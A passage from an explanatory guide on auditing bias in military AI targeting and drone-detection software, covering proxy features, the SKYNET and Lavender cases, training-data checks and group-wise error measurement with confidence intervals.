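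If the list is long, it makes sense to start with errors that could affect many people and that nobody is likely to catch. The error in the surrender row is likely to go uncaught if the software controls an autonomous weapon, because no analyst reviews the output before the attack.

### How a real link can flag mostly civilians

Prepaid phones show how much harm a proxy can do even when it is linked to fighting. According to SIPRI, a force might treat them as one of several signs that someone is a fighter, although many civilians in some communities use them. Suppose a region has 100,000 adults, of whom 1,000 are fighters and 5,000 are migrant workers, and the software flags everyone with a prepaid phone.

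| Group | Adults | Share with a prepaid phone | People flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters | 1,000 | 60% | 600 |
| Migrant workers | 5,000 | 50% | 2,500 |
| Other civilians | 94,000 | 10% | 9,400 |
| Total | 100,000 | 12.5% | 12,500 |

A fighter is six times as likely as an ordinary civilian to have such a phone. Yet only 600 of the 12,500 people flagged, or 4.8 percent, are fighters, because civilians outnumber fighters by 99 to 1 and even a small share of them is a large number of people. Migrant workers are 5 percent of civilians but 21 percent of the 11,900 civilians wrongly flagged.

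Developers would normally reply that no serious system relies on one feature. Suppose the software also requires a recent change of address, and that among prepaid phone users this applies to half of the fighters, 60 percent of the migrant workers and 10 percent of the other civilians. The software then flags 300 fighters, 1,500 migrant workers and 940 others. The share of fighters among those flagged has more than doubled, to 11 percent, and fewer civilians in every group are wrongly flagged. But migrant workers now make up 61 percent of the civilians flagged, and their risk has risen from 5 times that of other civilians to 30 times. A second proxy helps least when the same civilians share both features. The auditor should therefore list the groups at risk for the combination of features as well as for each feature separately. Deciding how to judge a result that lowers the risk for every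 group of civilians but widens the gap between them is part of measuring unequal errors.

### Where the bias comes from

In this example, the phone records are accurate and nobody meant to single out migrant workers. Under Blanchard and Bruun's categories, the skew could still have started in society, in developers' choices or in the way the force uses the software.

Migrant workers might rely on prepaid phones because companies refuse contracts to people without local papers. Accurate records then carry that inequality into the software. Uneven surveillance can also bias a model, even when every record is correct. Suppose two districts of equal population each have 100 fighters, but the force has watched the eastern one more closely and identified 40 fighters there and only 10 in the west. A model trained on those records would rate people in the east as four times as likely to be fighters.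 Collecting more data in the same way would only make the model more confident. SIPRI gives the example of a system trained on news images. If the media show dark-skinned terrorists more often than white ones, the system may become more likely to mark Black people as threats.

Developers add bias of their own when they choose features, write labeling instructions and decide what counts as good performance. A team might pick prepaid phone use as a feature because the data is easy to get. Blanchard and Bruun mention software trained to identify protected buildings using examples of Western architecture, such as churches. The software could overlook places of worship built in other styles, even if every label in its training data were correct.

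Bias can arise during use, even in software that was acceptable when the force bought it. If the war closes phone shops and drives people from their homes, the share of other civilians with prepaid phones might rise from 10 to 40 percent. The same rule would then flag 40,700 people instead of 12,500, and only 1.5 percent of them would be fighters. Some systems also keep learning from their users' decisions. If analysts approve marks in one district more readily than in another, such a system can start to mark more people in the first district.

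An auditor should note the suspected source beside each entry in the list, because different sources need different remedies. Checking the dataset may reveal missing groups or poor labels, but not changes that happen after the system is fielded. The force needs monitoring and limits on use to deal with those changes.

### How a model can rebuild a deleted attribute

A developer might try to prevent ethnic bias by deleting ethnicity from the data. Blanchard and Bruun warn that AI systems can reinforce inequalities even then, because they pick up patterns that developers are unlikely to notice. Suppose the 5,000 migrant workers are the region's only members of an ethnic minority. Among minority members, 80 percent call abroad every week and 90 percent live near workers' hostels, while each figure is 5 percent for everyone else. For simplicity, assume the two traits are independent within each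 group.

| Data the model combines | Minority members who fit | Others who fit | Minority share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,000 | 95,000 | 5% |
| Prepaid phone | 2,500 | 10,000 | 20% |
| Prepaid phone and weekly calls abroad | 2,000 | 500 | 80% |
| Both of these and a home near the hostels | 1,800 | 25 | 99% |

Together, these features identify minority members almost perfectly, even though none of them is ethnicity. Deleting the phone feature as well would hardly help, because the other two still pick out a group that is 94 percent minority.

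The model can reproduce analysts' prejudice without a concept of ethnicity. Training gives weight to any combination of features that predicts the labels. If earlier analysts labeled minority members as fighters too readily, a combination that is more common among that minority will help predict the "fighter" label. If the labels were fair, training would give that combination less weight.

Deleting ethnicity from the data also removes the information an auditor needs to compare errors between groups. It is usually better to withhold ethnicity from the model but let the auditor keep it in a separate, protected file.

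### Military-age men in US drone strikes

Armed forces relied on assumptions about groups of people long before they had AI software. One such assumption is that men of a certain age in a particular place are lawful targets. Blanchard and Bruun cite two works on it, Sarah Shoker's book *Military-age Males in Counterinsurgency and Drone Warfare* (2021) and a 2013 article by the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller. Heller's article is about signature strikes, which are attacks on people whose names the attacker does not know but whose behavior fits a pattern.

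The best-known allegation is that the Obama administration in effect counted all military-age men killed in a strike zone as combatants unless intelligence later proved them innocent. The New York Times reported this in May 2012, citing unnamed officials. The US government denied it in July 2016 when it published its own casualty figures, stating that military-age men could be non-combatants and that it did not treat everyone near a target as a combatant.

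If a force did count this way, its records would hide the bias an auditor is looking for. If a strike killed ten men, four of them farmers, the record would show ten dead fighters and no mistake. Software later trained on such records would learn to treat the farmers' clothes, tools and movements as signs of a fighter. A tester using the same records would then count the software as correct when it marked other farmers as fighters. The list of harms should therefore include adult men as a group at risk, even though a force may be used to thinking of civilians as women and children.

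### What the SKYNET slides document

The evidence on Skynet, the US program that searched Pakistani phone records for couriers, is firmer because its developers' slides leaked. The National Security Agency's *SKYNET* (2015), dated June 2012, describes how analysts started from the phones of seven known couriers. They measured 80 features of travel and phone use and looked for similar phones among about 55 million seen in Pakistan.

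To test the model, the analysts left out one courier's phone, trained it on the other six and a large random sample of phones, and checked whether it could find the phone they had left out. They repeated this for each courier and assumed that the random phones belonged to people who were not targets. At a threshold that missed half of the couriers, the model wrongly flagged 0.18 percent of the ordinary phones. The analysts then added training examples from intelligence reports that contained the word "courier", and this error rate fell to 0.008 percent.

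Both rates are small, but they produce large numbers when applied to 55 million. The slides don't include an estimate of the actual number of couriers, so the table uses an assumed total of 1,000.

| Wrong flags per ordinary phone | Ordinary phones flagged | Couriers found if 1,000 exist | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18% | 99,000 | 500 | 0.5% |
| 0.008% | 4,400 | 500 | 10% |

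At the lower rate, even half of the flags would be right only if Pakistan had 8,800 couriers. The rates are also uncertain because, with seven couriers, finding or missing one person changes the result by 14 percentage points. The analysts also kept only those phones from the intelligence reports that had "interesting" travel patterns. Since travel was one of the things the model measured, the new examples may have been unusually easy to recognize.

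When the analysts ran the improved model on all 55 million phones, 21 of the 500 highest scorers were "tasked", meaning the agency had already selected them for monitoring. A random selection of 500 would have included fewer than one on average, and the analysts concluded that they were on the right track. That conclusion is reasonable for a program that helps analysts decide where to look next. Using the scores as a basis for attack would be reckless, because the other 479 were not under monitoring, and monitoring does not prove that somebody is a courier.

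One slide shows the highest-scoring phone that had traveled to both Peshawar and Lahore. It probably belonged to Ahmed Zaidan, whom the slide lists as a member of al-Qaeda and an employee of the broadcaster Al Jazeera. Zaidan has denied being a member, and the slide contains no evidence that he was. A reporter who travels to meet militants can easily have the same movements and contacts as a courier. Any list of the harms such a system could cause should therefore include harm to journalists and others who travel for work, such as drivers and traders.

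The slides document the model, the test and the search of 55 million phones, but they do not mention strikes. The allegation that Skynet caused deaths appears in Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people*, which quotes the data scientist Patrick Ball calling the agency's methods "ridiculously optimistic". SC Magazine thought it unlikely that the algorithm was killing thousands, although a security researcher it interviewed shared Ball's concern about the small training set. Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?*, which also puts the number of wrong flags at about 99,000, adds that outsiders do not know whether the agency later refined the method or dropped it.

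### What officers allege about Lavender

The most detailed allegations about AI targeting concern Lavender, which the Israeli military reportedly used in Gaza after the Hamas-led attack of October 7, 2023. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant, and at its peak marked 37,000 people as potential targets. About two weeks into the war, staff reportedly checked several hundred of those marked and found that 90 percent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then allowed officers to adopt the lists without examining why the software had marked someone.

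If the 10 percent error rate held for the whole list, 3,700 people on it were marked by mistake. The true figure may have been higher, because the check reportedly measured affiliation with Hamas, which also ran Gaza's government, and many people who work for a government are not lawful targets. One officer, whom Abraham calls B., said that on days with too few targets the army attacked at a lower threshold, which normally leads to more errors.

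Skynet's 0.18 percent is the share of ordinary phones that the model flagged, while Lavender's 10 percent is the share of marked people who were marked by mistake. Calculated the same way as Skynet's, Lavender's rate would be about 0.16 percent, or 3,700 mistakes among roughly 2.3 million residents. The two systems would then have been about equally likely to flag a random civilian. Lavender's list would have contained a far higher share of real targets because militants made up much more of the population it searched.

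Abraham's sources also said that the people misidentified as militants included police and civil defense workers, relatives of militants, people with the same name and nickname as a militant, and people using a phone that had once been a militant's. Several biases seem to have contributed to these errors. A source who had worked with the data science team said developers had included civil defense workers in the training data under the label "Hamas operative", which made people with similar communication patterns more likely to receive high ratings. A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, lists frequent changes of phone or address as possible signs of a militant, but civilians displaced by war also change both often.

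B. described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, since the army assumed that the armed groups had no women in their ranks. Tests of operators would have to examine this haste, but the check was also biased, because it could catch Lavender's mistake if the person marked was a woman but not if he was a man. According to B., most mistakes arose when a militant gave his phone to a son, a brother or some other man, and the check would miss those cases. A mistake could also kill many more people than the one marked, because the army often bombed targets at home. Two sources said it accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant.

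The Israeli military rejected this account in its reply to the Guardian, denying that it uses an AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether a person is one. It called the system in question "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and said its directives require analysts to verify every target independently.

Part of that denial is hard to reconcile with Israeli officers' earlier public statements. In February 2023 the head of AI at Unit 8200 presented a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists", first used in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes that it was Lavender or a tool built on the same technology. The method learns from known militants and then searches for similar people among those whose status nobody has confirmed. The presentation supports the claim that the military had such software, but it does not confirm the reports of 37,000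 people marked, a 10 percent error rate or 20-second reviews. Nor does a directive requiring independent verification show how long analysts spent on it.

The officers' accounts also don't fully agree. One said the army stopped bombing low-ranking militants on a large scale after a week or two, while others said approval to rely on Lavender's lists came about two weeks into the war. Fortune (2024) could not verify the sources' claims, and RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that nobody can fully assess them without access to the military's systems.

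Critics have since drawn stronger conclusions. *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak, discusses an analysis that found that Lavender violates humanitarian law. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that AI made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. But Nadibaidze and colleagues noted in 2024 that most public information about Israel's targeting software comes from reporting by +972 and Local Call, so an auditor should not count every later article that repeats their figures as separate confirmation. The Israeli military has not released the sample check, the daily thresholds or any logs of review times, which could settle much of the dispute.

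## Auditing the training data

The list of possible harms tells an auditor which people and situations to look for in the training data. The auditor then works in a fixed order, recording where the data came from, comparing its coverage with the place of use, checking the labels, looking for shortcuts the model could learn, and writing down the gaps. Later steps depend on earlier ones; for example, an auditor can't tell whether footage covers the winter without knowing when it was filmed.

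### Where the data came from

For each batch of images, the auditor notes who filmed it, when and where, with which sensor and from what height, who labeled it under which instructions, and who has altered it since. These records are often incomplete. SeaDronesSee, a public collection of drone images of swimmers and boats, includes 3,172 images with no recorded altitude. *Maritime Small Object Detection from UAVs using Deep Learning* (2025) used the apparent size of the boats to estimate that most of these images were taken from above 200 meters. An auditor can fill gaps the same way if the record marks the figure as an estimate.

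Tracing the data can also reveal test images that are copies of training images. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, checked a repackaged version of HERIDAL, a set of aerial images from mountain search exercises. Of its 103 test images, 66 were exact copies of training images, so a model could do well on them by memorizing. Near copies, such as video frames taken a second apart, cause a similar problem. In a thermal dataset, Venkat and Anjali inferred 39 recording blocks from the frame numbers, and every block had frames in both the training and the test set. Their detector found 32.7 percent of people under that split, but only 12.3 percent when they kept whole blocks out of training. The comparison was exploratory and does not isolate the effect of near copies, but it is still a good reason to insist on test footage from separate flights, and preferably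 from separate places.

### Comparing coverage with the place of use

Coverage is how well a dataset includes the people and conditions that the software will encounter. It doesn't follow from size. According to DataEval's *Dataset Bias and Coverage*, a guide to data-checking software of that name, 100,000 images from one afternoon at one location may have far worse coverage than 5,000 from deliberately varied conditions. For the drone classifier, a comparison might look like this:

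| Dimension | Place of use | Training footage |
|---|---|---|
| Group | Townspeople, herders, people with disabilities | Almost only townspeople |
| Region | Dry, rocky hills | Green river plain |
| Season | All year | June to September |
| Sensor | Color camera, with a thermal camera planned for night flights | Color camera by day |
| Altitude | 80 to 300 meters | 30 to 100 meters |
| Clothing | Brown wool cloaks in winter | Light summer clothes |

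Studies of overhead imagery give an idea of how much such gaps matter. Archives of satellite images over-represent North America and Europe, according to *GeoMeld* (2026). *FairRSFM* (Hossain, Vaghasiya and colleagues, 2026) tested general-purpose satellite-image models separately in different kinds of landscape. One model scored 91 percent overall on a land-cover task but 84 percent in its worst landscape. On a crop-mapping task, the score fell from 27 percent overall to 18 percent in dry and rocky regions. These models classify land rather than people, so the results only suggest that a person detector might have similar problems. A better average also does not guarantee more even results. *GeoBS* (2025) found that one satellite-image model was almost always more accurate than another, yet its performance varied much more from place to place.

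Darkness had the most extreme effect on the detection of people. For *AegisBench*, Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) took two search-and-rescue datasets filmed in clear daylight and altered the test images to imitate smoke, rain, dust, floods and low light. On one dataset, three detectors missed at most 11 percent of the people they had found in the original images when rain was simulated. Under severe underexposure, comparable to dim dusk, all three detected no one in either dataset. *AegisBench* also reports only 2 detections among 759 people in 300 real night images from drones. A frame in which everyone is missed looks the same on the screen as an empty one, so planners would have no sign that they were about to undercount civilians.

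Altitude and clothing are harder to match with public data. *More Clear, More Flexible, More Precise* (2025) describes a drone dataset whose makers capped altitude at 100 meters because civil rules usually limit small drones to about 120. In Venkat and Anjali's footage, a standard detector ranked a walking person among its 16 strongest detections in up to 92 percent of frames from 117 meters. For someone who kept still in earth tones, neither of their two detectors did so in more than 7.5 percent of frames. The clips also differ in pose and day, so they don't isolate the effect of clothing, but a herder resting in a brown cloak would present the same combination of difficulties.

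### When a group has a hundred examples

Suppose the drone classifier's training set contains 200,000 labeled examples of people, of which 0.05 percent, or 100, show wheelchair users. These may show fewer than 100 different people, since ten people in ten frames each would produce the same count. Four seasons, two sensors and three altitude ranges make 24 combinations, so 100 examples spread evenly would leave about four for each. Real footage would be spread unevenly, leaving many combinations with no examples.

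War can widen the mismatch. SIPRI cites a wartime rise in disability from about 16 percent of the population to as much as 30 percent. Most disabled people do not use wheelchairs, but suppose 1 percent of a town's residents did before the war and that share grew in the same proportion. The training set would then underrepresent wheelchair users by a factor of 20 before the war and almost 38 during it.

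Showing the model the same 100 examples more often adds no new wheelchairs, camera angles or streets. Public data offers limited help. *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (2025) describes a dataset of more than 17,000 images of people with mobility aids, all taken indoors in places such as hospitals. DataEval's Sufficiency tool predicts how a model would perform with more data. This can help a developer decide how much to collect, but a forecast based on 100 similar examples is probably unreliable.

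### Groups that the camera does not show

Wheelchairs are visible in drone footage, but an auditor trying to count women or members of a religious minority often can't tell who they are. *When Gender is Hard to See* (Mbongo, Hambarde and Proença, 2025) describes software that infers gender from images taken from up to 120 meters away, where faces are blurred or missing. The software uses hairstyle, clothing, footwear and bags, and labels people it can't classify "Unknown". One of its cues is high heels, which would be little use in a village where men and women both wear long robes. Thermal cameras record heat, so they don't show the color of clothing or skin, and no camera shows ethnicity or deafness directly.

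Leaving out images that lack a label can distort a comparison. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) tested a common person detector on ground-level photographs and found only small differences by perceived gender, ethnicity and skin tone. In one of the test datasets, about 10 percent of the images had no skin-tone label, and leaving them out made detection look about 3 points better in the skin-tone results than in the gender results. A likely reason is that people whose skin tone nobody could judge were also hard to detect. The auditor should therefore report "Unknown" as a separate group.

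Staged filming avoids the guesswork because the organizers know who is in the picture. In *PMMA*, Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026) filmed volunteers with wheelchairs, walkers and canes and labeled more than 28,000 images. But the volunteers were all graduate students who didn't normally use these aids, and the filming took place in one parking lot on one day, with three wheelchairs, so the images have little variety. The students may also move differently in a wheelchair than someone who has used one for years.

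Local experts can point out what outsiders would not think to film, such as the way herders carry their sticks. They can sometimes also identify a group from context, for instance when only one community uses a certain path. Their knowledge may be out of date if they left years ago, and an adviser from one community may misjudge another. It helps to ask several people from different communities and record where they disagree.

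Developers can also generate synthetic scenes, which can show a wheelchair user from any height and in any light. *WheelPose* (2024) took this approach because real training data lacked wheelchair users. However, a model may learn the artificial version of a condition rather than the real one. Vinaykumar and Kamasani's detectors, trained on artificially darkened images, found an extra 6 to 19 percent of the people in darker artificial images, but the gain did not carry over to real night images. An auditor can therefore use synthetic scenes to discover failures, but should ask for real footage before accepting that a developer has fixed one.

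### Checking the labels

Labelers' most common mistake is missing an object, which leaves no trace in the data. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) had people relabel four widely used sets of street scenes and everyday photographs. The new labels covered 5 to 60 percent more objects than the originals, partly because the original labelers had skipped some areas on purpose. Wrong categories were rare. Most of the missing objects were small, partly hidden or crowded together, and nearly everyone in drone footage appears small.

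During training, an unlabeled person normally counts as background, so the model learns to ignore people who look similar. If labelers overlooked a larger share of women under market awnings than of men in the open, the labels are biased. A test that uses the same labels will not reveal this bias, because it does not count the model's failure to detect an unlabeled woman as an error.

*Smooth bounding box for object detection* (2026) attributes box-drawing errors to individual labelers' fatigue rather than to particular images. If one person labeled all the hill footage, the labels for herders may contain that person's errors, so managers should spread each group's footage over several labelers. Penquitt and colleagues found that labelers tend to confirm a category already proposed, though the effect was weak or absent in one of the datasets. This is a risk wherever a model proposes "fighter"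 and a tired labeler only has to click to accept it.

In tests by Penquitt and colleagues, software for finding label errors did well on artificial errors but struggled with real ones. The auditor therefore needs people to relabel a random sample, plus extra images of the groups at risk, from scratch and without proposed labels. Penquitt and colleagues first had labelers mark every possible object in repeated rounds, then collected at least 11 opinions on each object's category. If seven people choose "fighter" and four choose "civilian", recording the split preserves the doubt that a single label would hide.

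A common measure of agreement between two labelers is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two labelers judge the same 1,000 people. Both call 40 of them fighters and 900 civilians. They disagree about the other 60, and each calls a different 30 of those fighters. They agree on 94 percent of people, but because each labeler calls 7 percent of people fighters, they would agree on about 87 percent by chance (0.07² + 0.93²). Kappa is (0.94 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87), or about 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The auditor should calculate kappa for each group, since labelers may agree about townspeople and disagree about herders. When labelers also draw the boxes, someone first has to match the boxes that mark the same person. *KαLOS finds Consensus* (2026) proposes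 a method for measuring agreement in such tasks.

Labelers can agree on a label that is wrong. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.86 between two labelers on 102 images, but also reports having to remove 75 test images taken from PMMA because they were labeled "powered" when PMMA's own description said the wheelchairs were self-propelled. A labeler who has never visited the hills could similarly mislabel a herder's stick, and a colleague with the same training could make the same mistake.

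### When past decisions serve as the truth

Labelers can see a rifle in an image, but they usually can't tell whether somebody belongs to an armed group. Developers may therefore take that label from intelligence files or strike records, which can contain a force's mistakes, as in the example of the farmers recorded as dead fighters.

Suppose strike records list 1,000 people as fighters, but 200 of them were civilians. A model tested against these records gets a perfect score if it copies them exactly, even though a fifth of the people it marks as fighters are civilians. A better model that marks only the 800 real fighters appears to miss 20 percent of the fighters, so a developer who trusts the scores will choose the worse model.

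The auditor has to trace each "fighter" label to its evidence and sort the labels by how strong that evidence is. Footage of someone firing at troops is stronger evidence than an analyst's assessment, and the fact that a strike killed someone is not evidence that they were a fighter. People who recheck the labels should not know whether a strike followed. The auditor should check "civilian" labels just as carefully, because they often mean only that nobody suspected the person, as in Skynet's random sample of phones.

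The test set should exclude labels based only on an earlier decision to strike. If too few well-supported labels remain to measure the misidentification rate, the auditor should report that as a finding.

### Looking for shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with what the label means. A standard example is a model that recognizes cows by the grass around them. HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB's *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) describes a hypothetical case in which a harpoon on a fishing boat raises the software's score for "military". An auditor who suspected this shortcut would count how many civilian boats in the training images carry harpoons.

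The drone classifier could learn to use the time of day as a shortcut. Suppose its training footage shows 500 fighters, 450 of them at dusk, and 500 civilians, 50 of them at dusk. A rule that labeled everyone at dusk a fighter and everyone else a civilian would be right 90 percent of the time on this footage. A model that learned this rule would label farmers walking home at dusk as fighters.

DataEval's Balance check looks for such links. It calculates the mutual information between the label and a recorded factor, meaning how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other:

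I(label; factor) = Σ P(label, factor) × log [P(label, factor) / (P(label) × P(factor))]

The sum runs over every combination of label and factor. For two factors that each take a limited set of values, DataEval divides the result by the smaller of their two entropies, which measure the uncertainty in each factor. This gives a score from 0 to 1. In the dusk example, the mutual information is 0.53 bits and both entropies are 1 bit, so the score is 0.53. Knowing the time of day removes about half of the uncertainty about who is a fighter. The remedy is to film more civilians at dusk and more fighters, or soldiers playing them, at midday. Finding out whether the model uses the shortcut requires tests on the model itself.

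An auditor can check the balance of a dataset only for factors that somebody recorded. *A survey of Identification and mitigation of Machine Learning algorithmic biases* (2022) describes a satellite dataset in which about 3 percent of the images have a blue haze that can lead a model to mistake land for water. The labels record the type of land but not the haze, so the auditor also has to look at the images, starting with those the model gets wrong.

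### What the DataEval tools compute

DataEval is an open-source software library that the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office funded. It belongs to JATIC, a collection of tools for testing AI that OpenTeams' *Using JATIC tools* catalogs. These checks are the most useful for a bias audit:

| Check | What it computes | What it might reveal | Limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance | How much a recorded factor reveals about the label | Fighters appear mostly at dusk | Scores can be too high in small samples |
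| Parity | The same kind of link, with a test of statistical significance | One camera filmed most of the fighters | Needs at least five examples of each combination |
| Diversity | How evenly the data is spread over a factor's values | Most footage comes from summer | Evenness may not match the planned use |
| Coverage | Which images have few similar images near them | One isolated image of a wheelchair user | Cannot flag a group with no images |
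| Completeness | How much of the possible variation the images use | All flights took place in clear daylight | Depends on the model that measures similarity |
| Duplicates | Groups of identical or very similar images | Test frames repeat training frames | Someone has to decide how similar is too similar |

If 85 percent of the footage comes from summer and 5 percent from each of the other seasons, DataEval's default diversity score is about 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. OpenTeams' *dataeval Bias Tutorial* treats scores between 0.1 and 0.4 as a sign of skew that developers should correct. But a force that plans to fly only in winter needs winter footage, and a dataset with only winter footage would score 0, so a person still has to compare the scores with the planned use.

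One version of the coverage check flags a fixed percentage of the most isolated images in any dataset, however good, so the number of flagged images does not measure the dataset's quality. The check is useful because it helps the auditor find the rare cases.

### Writing down the gaps

Each gap gets an entry with the evidence for it, the harm it could cause, the planned remedy and the person responsible. For the drone classifier, one entry might record that there is no winter footage from the hills, that the software could miss herders in brown cloaks, and that the head of data will obtain footage by November. If that fails, the unit is not allowed to use the software there in winter. The entry should separate "no herders in the footage", which more filming would fix, from "nobody recorded who is a herder", which may need only a knowledgeable person to review existing footage.

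Some gaps in the data will remain. Most of the experts SIPRI consulted argued against using autonomous weapons in populated areas, because representative data is harder to assemble the more an environment changes. SIPRI adds that developers may be unable to foresee where a force will use their system. A later user can then check the record of gaps to see where the data does not support using the system.

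### Representative data and the surveillance of local people

Filming more herders would close the gap in the data, but it would also put more herders under surveillance, a risk that SIPRI warns of. The case for filming them is that people missing from the data face a greater risk of death from the software's errors. But footage of where herders walk, pray and sleep can also help a force find them, and people who live under a foreign drone can't meaningfully refuse to be filmed.

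The conflict is less severe for test data than for training data, because a test needs fewer people. A force could film consenting volunteers from a similar community elsewhere, as long as the auditor records how the volunteers differ from the people in the hills. If it films local people, it can limit the footage to the particular gap, keep it away from intelligence staff and set a date for deleting it.

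Blurring faces gives only partial protection. The 467 images collected for the wheelchair benchmark have blurred faces but unblurred license plates and signs, and the blurring in its images from other sources was not verified. In aerial images, a person's house and daily route can identify them even if their face isn't visible. If there is no acceptable way to collect the data, the force can go without it and not use the software in that area.

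### When the supplier withholds the data

Suppliers often treat training data as a trade secret. SIPRI notes that many military systems also build on general-purpose models that private companies trained, so even the supplier may not know everything the data contains. An auditor who can run the software can still learn a lot by testing it. Vinaykumar and Kamasani published their tools so that others can test any detector under the same simulated conditions, and JATIC includes a similar toolkit, NRTK. The auditor should use newly filmed images, because without the training data nobody can rule out that the model was trained on older ones.

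Such a test can show that the software fails to find people at night, but not why. The cause might be missing night footage, poor labels or a camera that captures too little light, and each needs a different fix. A successful test is also limited evidence of what the training data contains. If the software detects 30 volunteers in wheelchairs, its training data might include many wheelchair users, or the volunteers might have been easy to see.

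Knowing which general-purpose model a system is built on gives the auditor some clues. If the model learned mainly from ground-level photographs, it will probably be less accurate on aerial images. *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025) reports drops of 30 and 50 percent for two well-known detectors. *GeoBS* found less geographic bias in general-purpose models than in models built for a single task, but the amount still varied considerably between general-purpose models, so the auditor can't assume that a very large dataset has solved the problem.

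As a compromise, the supplier may agree, preferably in the purchase contract, to let an independent examiner run the data checks on the supplier's premises and hand over only the counts and scores. The examiner should choose which images to inspect at random, because the supplier could otherwise present its best footage. If the supplier allows neither an inspection nor a test of the model, the auditor has to record every group on the list of harms as untested.

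## Measuring whether errors fall unequally

An auditor checks whether errors fall unequally by running the finished software on footage its developers never used and counting the mistakes separately for each group of people. The arithmetic is simple, but it is harder to make the test resemble real use and to judge how much a small number of examples can prove.

### Groups, conditions and threshold

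The auditor chooses which groups to compare from the list of possible harms, and which conditions to test (light, season, height, clothing) from the comparison between the data and the place of use. The auditor writes both down before anyone sees a result, because people who have seen the results may be tempted to choose groups that hide a gap.

The test has to use the threshold that the unit will use in the field, because the threshold affects both the number of errors and the size of the gap between groups. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) ran eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians in street scenes from 31 European cities. One detector missed 6 percent of them at the lowest threshold and 51 percent at a threshold of 0.75. It missed people standing with their legs together more often than people in mid-stride, and this gap grew from 5 to 16 percentage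 points over the same range.

For their drone tests, Vinaykumar and Kamasani set each detector's threshold once, on clear images, and kept it for every other condition, because a crew can't retune the software during a mission. They also calculated a score that covers all thresholds, to check whether a lower one would have improved the results. In mild darkness this score fell from 0.835 to 0.001 for one detector, so lowering its threshold would not have helped.

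The auditor should also test the exact version the unit will fly. When Vinaykumar and Kamasani trained the same detector three times, the three versions found between 18 and 23 percent of people in mild darkness. A gap of a few percentage points between groups could therefore appear or vanish after retraining.

Finally, the auditor needs a rule for what counts as finding a person. Both studies counted a person as found only if the overlap between the software's box and the true box was at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. When a person fills only a few pixels, a small shift of the box can turn a detection into a miss, so it is worth checking whether a looser rule changes the gaps for children or people filmed from high up.

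### Counting the errors

Suppose the auditor tests a new version of the drone classifier on 9,500 civilians from group A and 500 from group B. Each group's false positive rate is the share of its tested civilians who wrongly get a red box.

| Group | Civilians tested | Wrongly marked as fighters | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9,500 | 95 | 1% |
| B | 500 | 20 | 4% |
| Both | 10,000 | 115 | 1.15% |

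The overall rate of 1.15 percent is close to group A's rate because A makes up 95 percent of the sample. It does not show that a civilian in group B is four times as likely to be marked as one in group A.

The auditor calculates the rate of missed civilians in the same way, dividing the number of civilians the software failed to detect by the number present. This requires an independent record of who was there, which is easiest to get when the auditor stages the scene. The audit report should show the two rates together, since a group can have a low misidentification rate simply because the software rarely detects its members.

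False detections cannot be divided by group. If the software reports a person where there is only a shadow, there is no one whose age or ethnicity could be recorded. Khoshkdahan and colleagues left false detections out of their group comparison for this reason. An auditor can still count them by place and condition.

### How much a small group can prove

Another 500 people from group B would probably not produce exactly 20 errors. A 95 percent confidence interval shows the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. If many auditors repeated the test and calculated such an interval, about 95 percent of their intervals would contain the true rate. The simplest formula, where r is the measured rate and n the number of people, is:

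r ± 1.96 × √(r × (1 − r) / n)

This gives a range of roughly 2.3 to 5.7 percent for group B (4 percent plus or minus 1.7 points) and 0.8 to 1.2 percent for group A. The intervals are far apart, so chance is a poor explanation for the gap, but the true ratio of group B's rate to group A's could be anywhere from about 2.5 to 6.4. The Wilson interval, a variant that works better with few errors, is 2.6 to 6.1 percent for group B.

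A 3 percent limit set by the force would fall inside group B's interval, so neither the auditor nor the force could show whether the software meets it. Since civilians bear the risk, the software should pass for a group only if the upper end of that group's interval is below the limit.

Software that makes no errors on a small group in a test may still have a true error rate of several percent. Suppose it detects all 60 wheelchair users in a test. If its true miss rate were 5 percent, the chance of this result would be 0.95^60, or about 4.6 percent, so a perfect score is still just compatible with a miss rate of about 5 percent. As a rule of thumb, after n trials without an error, the true error rate could be as high as 3/n. To show that the miss rate is below 3 percent, the auditor therefore needs to test about 100 wheelchair users without a miss. Showing that it is below 1 percent takes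 about 300.

Some common methods of calculating a confidence interval fail when the observed rate is zero. The simple formula gives an interval with no width, and so does the bootstrap, which recalculates the rate on many random resamples of the test images. When Vinaykumar and Kamasani's detectors found none of 337 people in simulated severe darkness, every resample also gave zero. By the rule of thumb, the true detection rate could still have been almost 1 percent. This error hardly matters when a detector has plainly failed, but it would be dangerous to be falsely certain that a detector's miss rate is zero.

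These formulas all assume the examples are independent. If the 500 examples from group B show 100 people in five nearly identical frames each, the test contains little more information than one with 100 examples, and the Wilson interval widens to about 1.6 to 9.8 percent. The auditor should count people instead of frames, or resample whole flights if people from the same flight were filmed under the same conditions.

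### Combinations of conditions

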